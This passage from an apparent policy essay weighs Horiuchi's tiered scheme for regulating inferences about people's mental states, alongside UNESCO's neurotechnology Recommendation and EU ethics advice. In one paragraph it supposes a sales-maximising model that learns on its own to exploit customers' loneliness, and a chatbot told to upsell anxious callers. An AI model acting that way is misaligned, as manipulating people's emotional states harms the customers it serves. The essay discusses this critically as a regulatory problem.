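### What a source-based rule gains and loses

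A rule about neural data is relatively easy to apply. An inspector can see a headset, and a company can tell from its product's design whether it needs legal advice. Horiuchi accepts this, and also accepts that such rules draw attention to devices that are invasive or hard to take off. Such rules also don't turn every impression one person forms of another into a legal matter.

The boundary is less clear for wristbands. Peripheral nerves control the sweat glands, so a sensor that measures how well the skin conducts electricity is arguably measuring nervous activity, though a vendor could reply that the sensor measures only sweat.

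The larger problem is that if a law makes brain signals expensive to use, an employer can buy a score based on emails instead. HireVue made a similar switch, though no regulator forced it to, when it stopped analysing applicants' faces but kept analysing their language. Words are also cheaper to collect than brain signals, and employers already have plenty of them.

### UNESCO's recommendation and the EU's ethics advice

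UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has gone furthest towards covering all sources of data. Its 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The Recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025) and applies to neural data and to other data that can reveal mental states. A guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions lists eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples of this other data. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) adds facial expression analysis, so the Recommendation covers much of emotion recognition.

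Horiuchi reads the Recommendation as covering both versions of the applicant's score. Under the Recommendation, governments should consider treating all such data as sensitive and should regulate according to risk. But it does not specify exactly when duties begin, who has them or what an injured person can do, and Horiuchi tries to fill these gaps.

The Recommendation relies heavily on consent in the workplace. According to the national commissions' guide, employers should consult workers and decide with them before introducing neurotechnology, and each worker should be free to opt in and to leave at any time. The EU and California bans are stricter on emotion inference because they apply even if a worker agrees. The Recommendation also calls on states to address manipulation, including nudging, neuromarketing and marketing during sleep, but does not specify what they should prohibit.

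The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued a statement on AI and neurotechnology on 8 September 2026. The group argues in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that protecting individual records is too narrow an approach. It wants policymakers to consider the whole infrastructure that collects and reuses neural data, including devices, cloud services, AI models and business practices.

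ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) reports that the group recommends stronger protection under EU data protection law for neural data and inferences drawn from them. The group also wants safeguards against disproportionate control when organisations use these inferences in important decisions, and a review of whether existing EU law is adequate. Protecting the inferences would settle the doubt about California's definition. But the recommendation covers only inferences drawn from neural data, so it would help the applicant with the wearable device but not the one whose posts the employer analysed.

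The group justifies special treatment for neuro-AI by saying that it can infer hidden mental states, adapt to people, personalise influence and shape their thinking through feedback. A text-only chatbot could do all of this too, and the group itself draws a comparison with large language models. Its reasons therefore support a broader rule than the one it recommends. Horiuchi would reserve extra duties for features that a chatbot lacks, such as a sensor inside the body.

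### Whether the trigger covers ordinary language

A rule about inferences from any data might cover much harmless software, since almost any analysis of language can reveal something about the writer. Horiuchi replies that the scheme would apply only when someone produces or uses a representation as evidence about a particular person's mind, not whenever a system is able to infer moods. It would not cover an email program that labels a draft "curt", because the label describes the draft, but it would cover an employer that collects those labels to find hostile employees.

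This works fairly well when somebody has decided to infer a mental state. A business that instructs its chatbot to notice anxious callers and offer them longer contracts clearly meets the conditions. An ordinary chatbot that becomes more concise when a customer sounds irritated probably doesn't meet them.

A model trained only to maximise sales is much harder to classify. It might learn to respond to signs of loneliness without anybody asking it to and without producing a score. Under Horiuchi's definition, even a list of numbers inside a model can count if its actual function is to represent a mental state. An authority would have to find those numbers and work out what they do, or compare the model's replies to lonely and contented customers. Tier 1 would also require letting people stop the inference, which may be impossible if the same model is also needed to interpret their messages.

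### Whether regulation would lend authority to weak science

Once a law recognises "mental-state inference" as a category, employers may start to treat the results as facts about people's minds. Because of this danger, Horiuchi's scheme regulates "attributions" and avoids the term "mental data". A score does not become valid just because the rules cover it, and the company must justify the score or stop relying on it.

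That is the right answer in law, but a vendor could still advertise its software as "Tier 3 compliant", and a personnel manager could think this means it works. The requirement to validate a score for its actual use protects better than the choice of words, if reviewers are willing to reject products. They would have to reject many, because the evidence on reading emotions from faces is weak.

### Whether to regulate only what people do with inferences

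Horiuchi considers rules on activities and uses alone the most serious alternative. For example, a legislature could forbid employers to base hiring on psychological scores, without creating a new legal category. Muñoz's essay in The Transmitter favours rules based on how people use neural data. Horiuchi agrees that such rules should take priority wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly.

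He argues that his scheme would protect people earlier in the process. A testing company might label a woman unstable, and the label might pass through two other firms before an employer saw it. A ban on using the label in hiring would not help her until then, whereas his rules would let her challenge it before then and would require each holder to record its origin. This is a good reason to regulate stored profiles, but a weaker reason to regulate a chatbot that reacts to someone's mood and keeps no record, because almost everything that matters in that case happens when the chatbot uses the inference.

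### A scheme that no regulator has tried

Horiuchi accepts that the tiers are a provisional legal design not based on any experiment, and that experience might support two or four tiers instead of three. Applying terms such as "substantial disadvantage" and "core attribute" requires judgement, and companies would often be the first to judge their own products. The maker of the companion app would surely say that its loneliness rating measures a momentary reaction, not a core attribute.

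Before passing a law, a government could cheaply test part of the proposal by giving several regulators the same descriptions of 50 systems and seeing how often they chose the same tier. Disagreement would show which terms needed clearer definitions, though agreement would not prove that the duties protected anyone. The higher tiers also need reviewers who understand the software and the psychology. Horiuchi argues that a country without such reviewers should not permit the riskier practices "merely because a decision tree exists".
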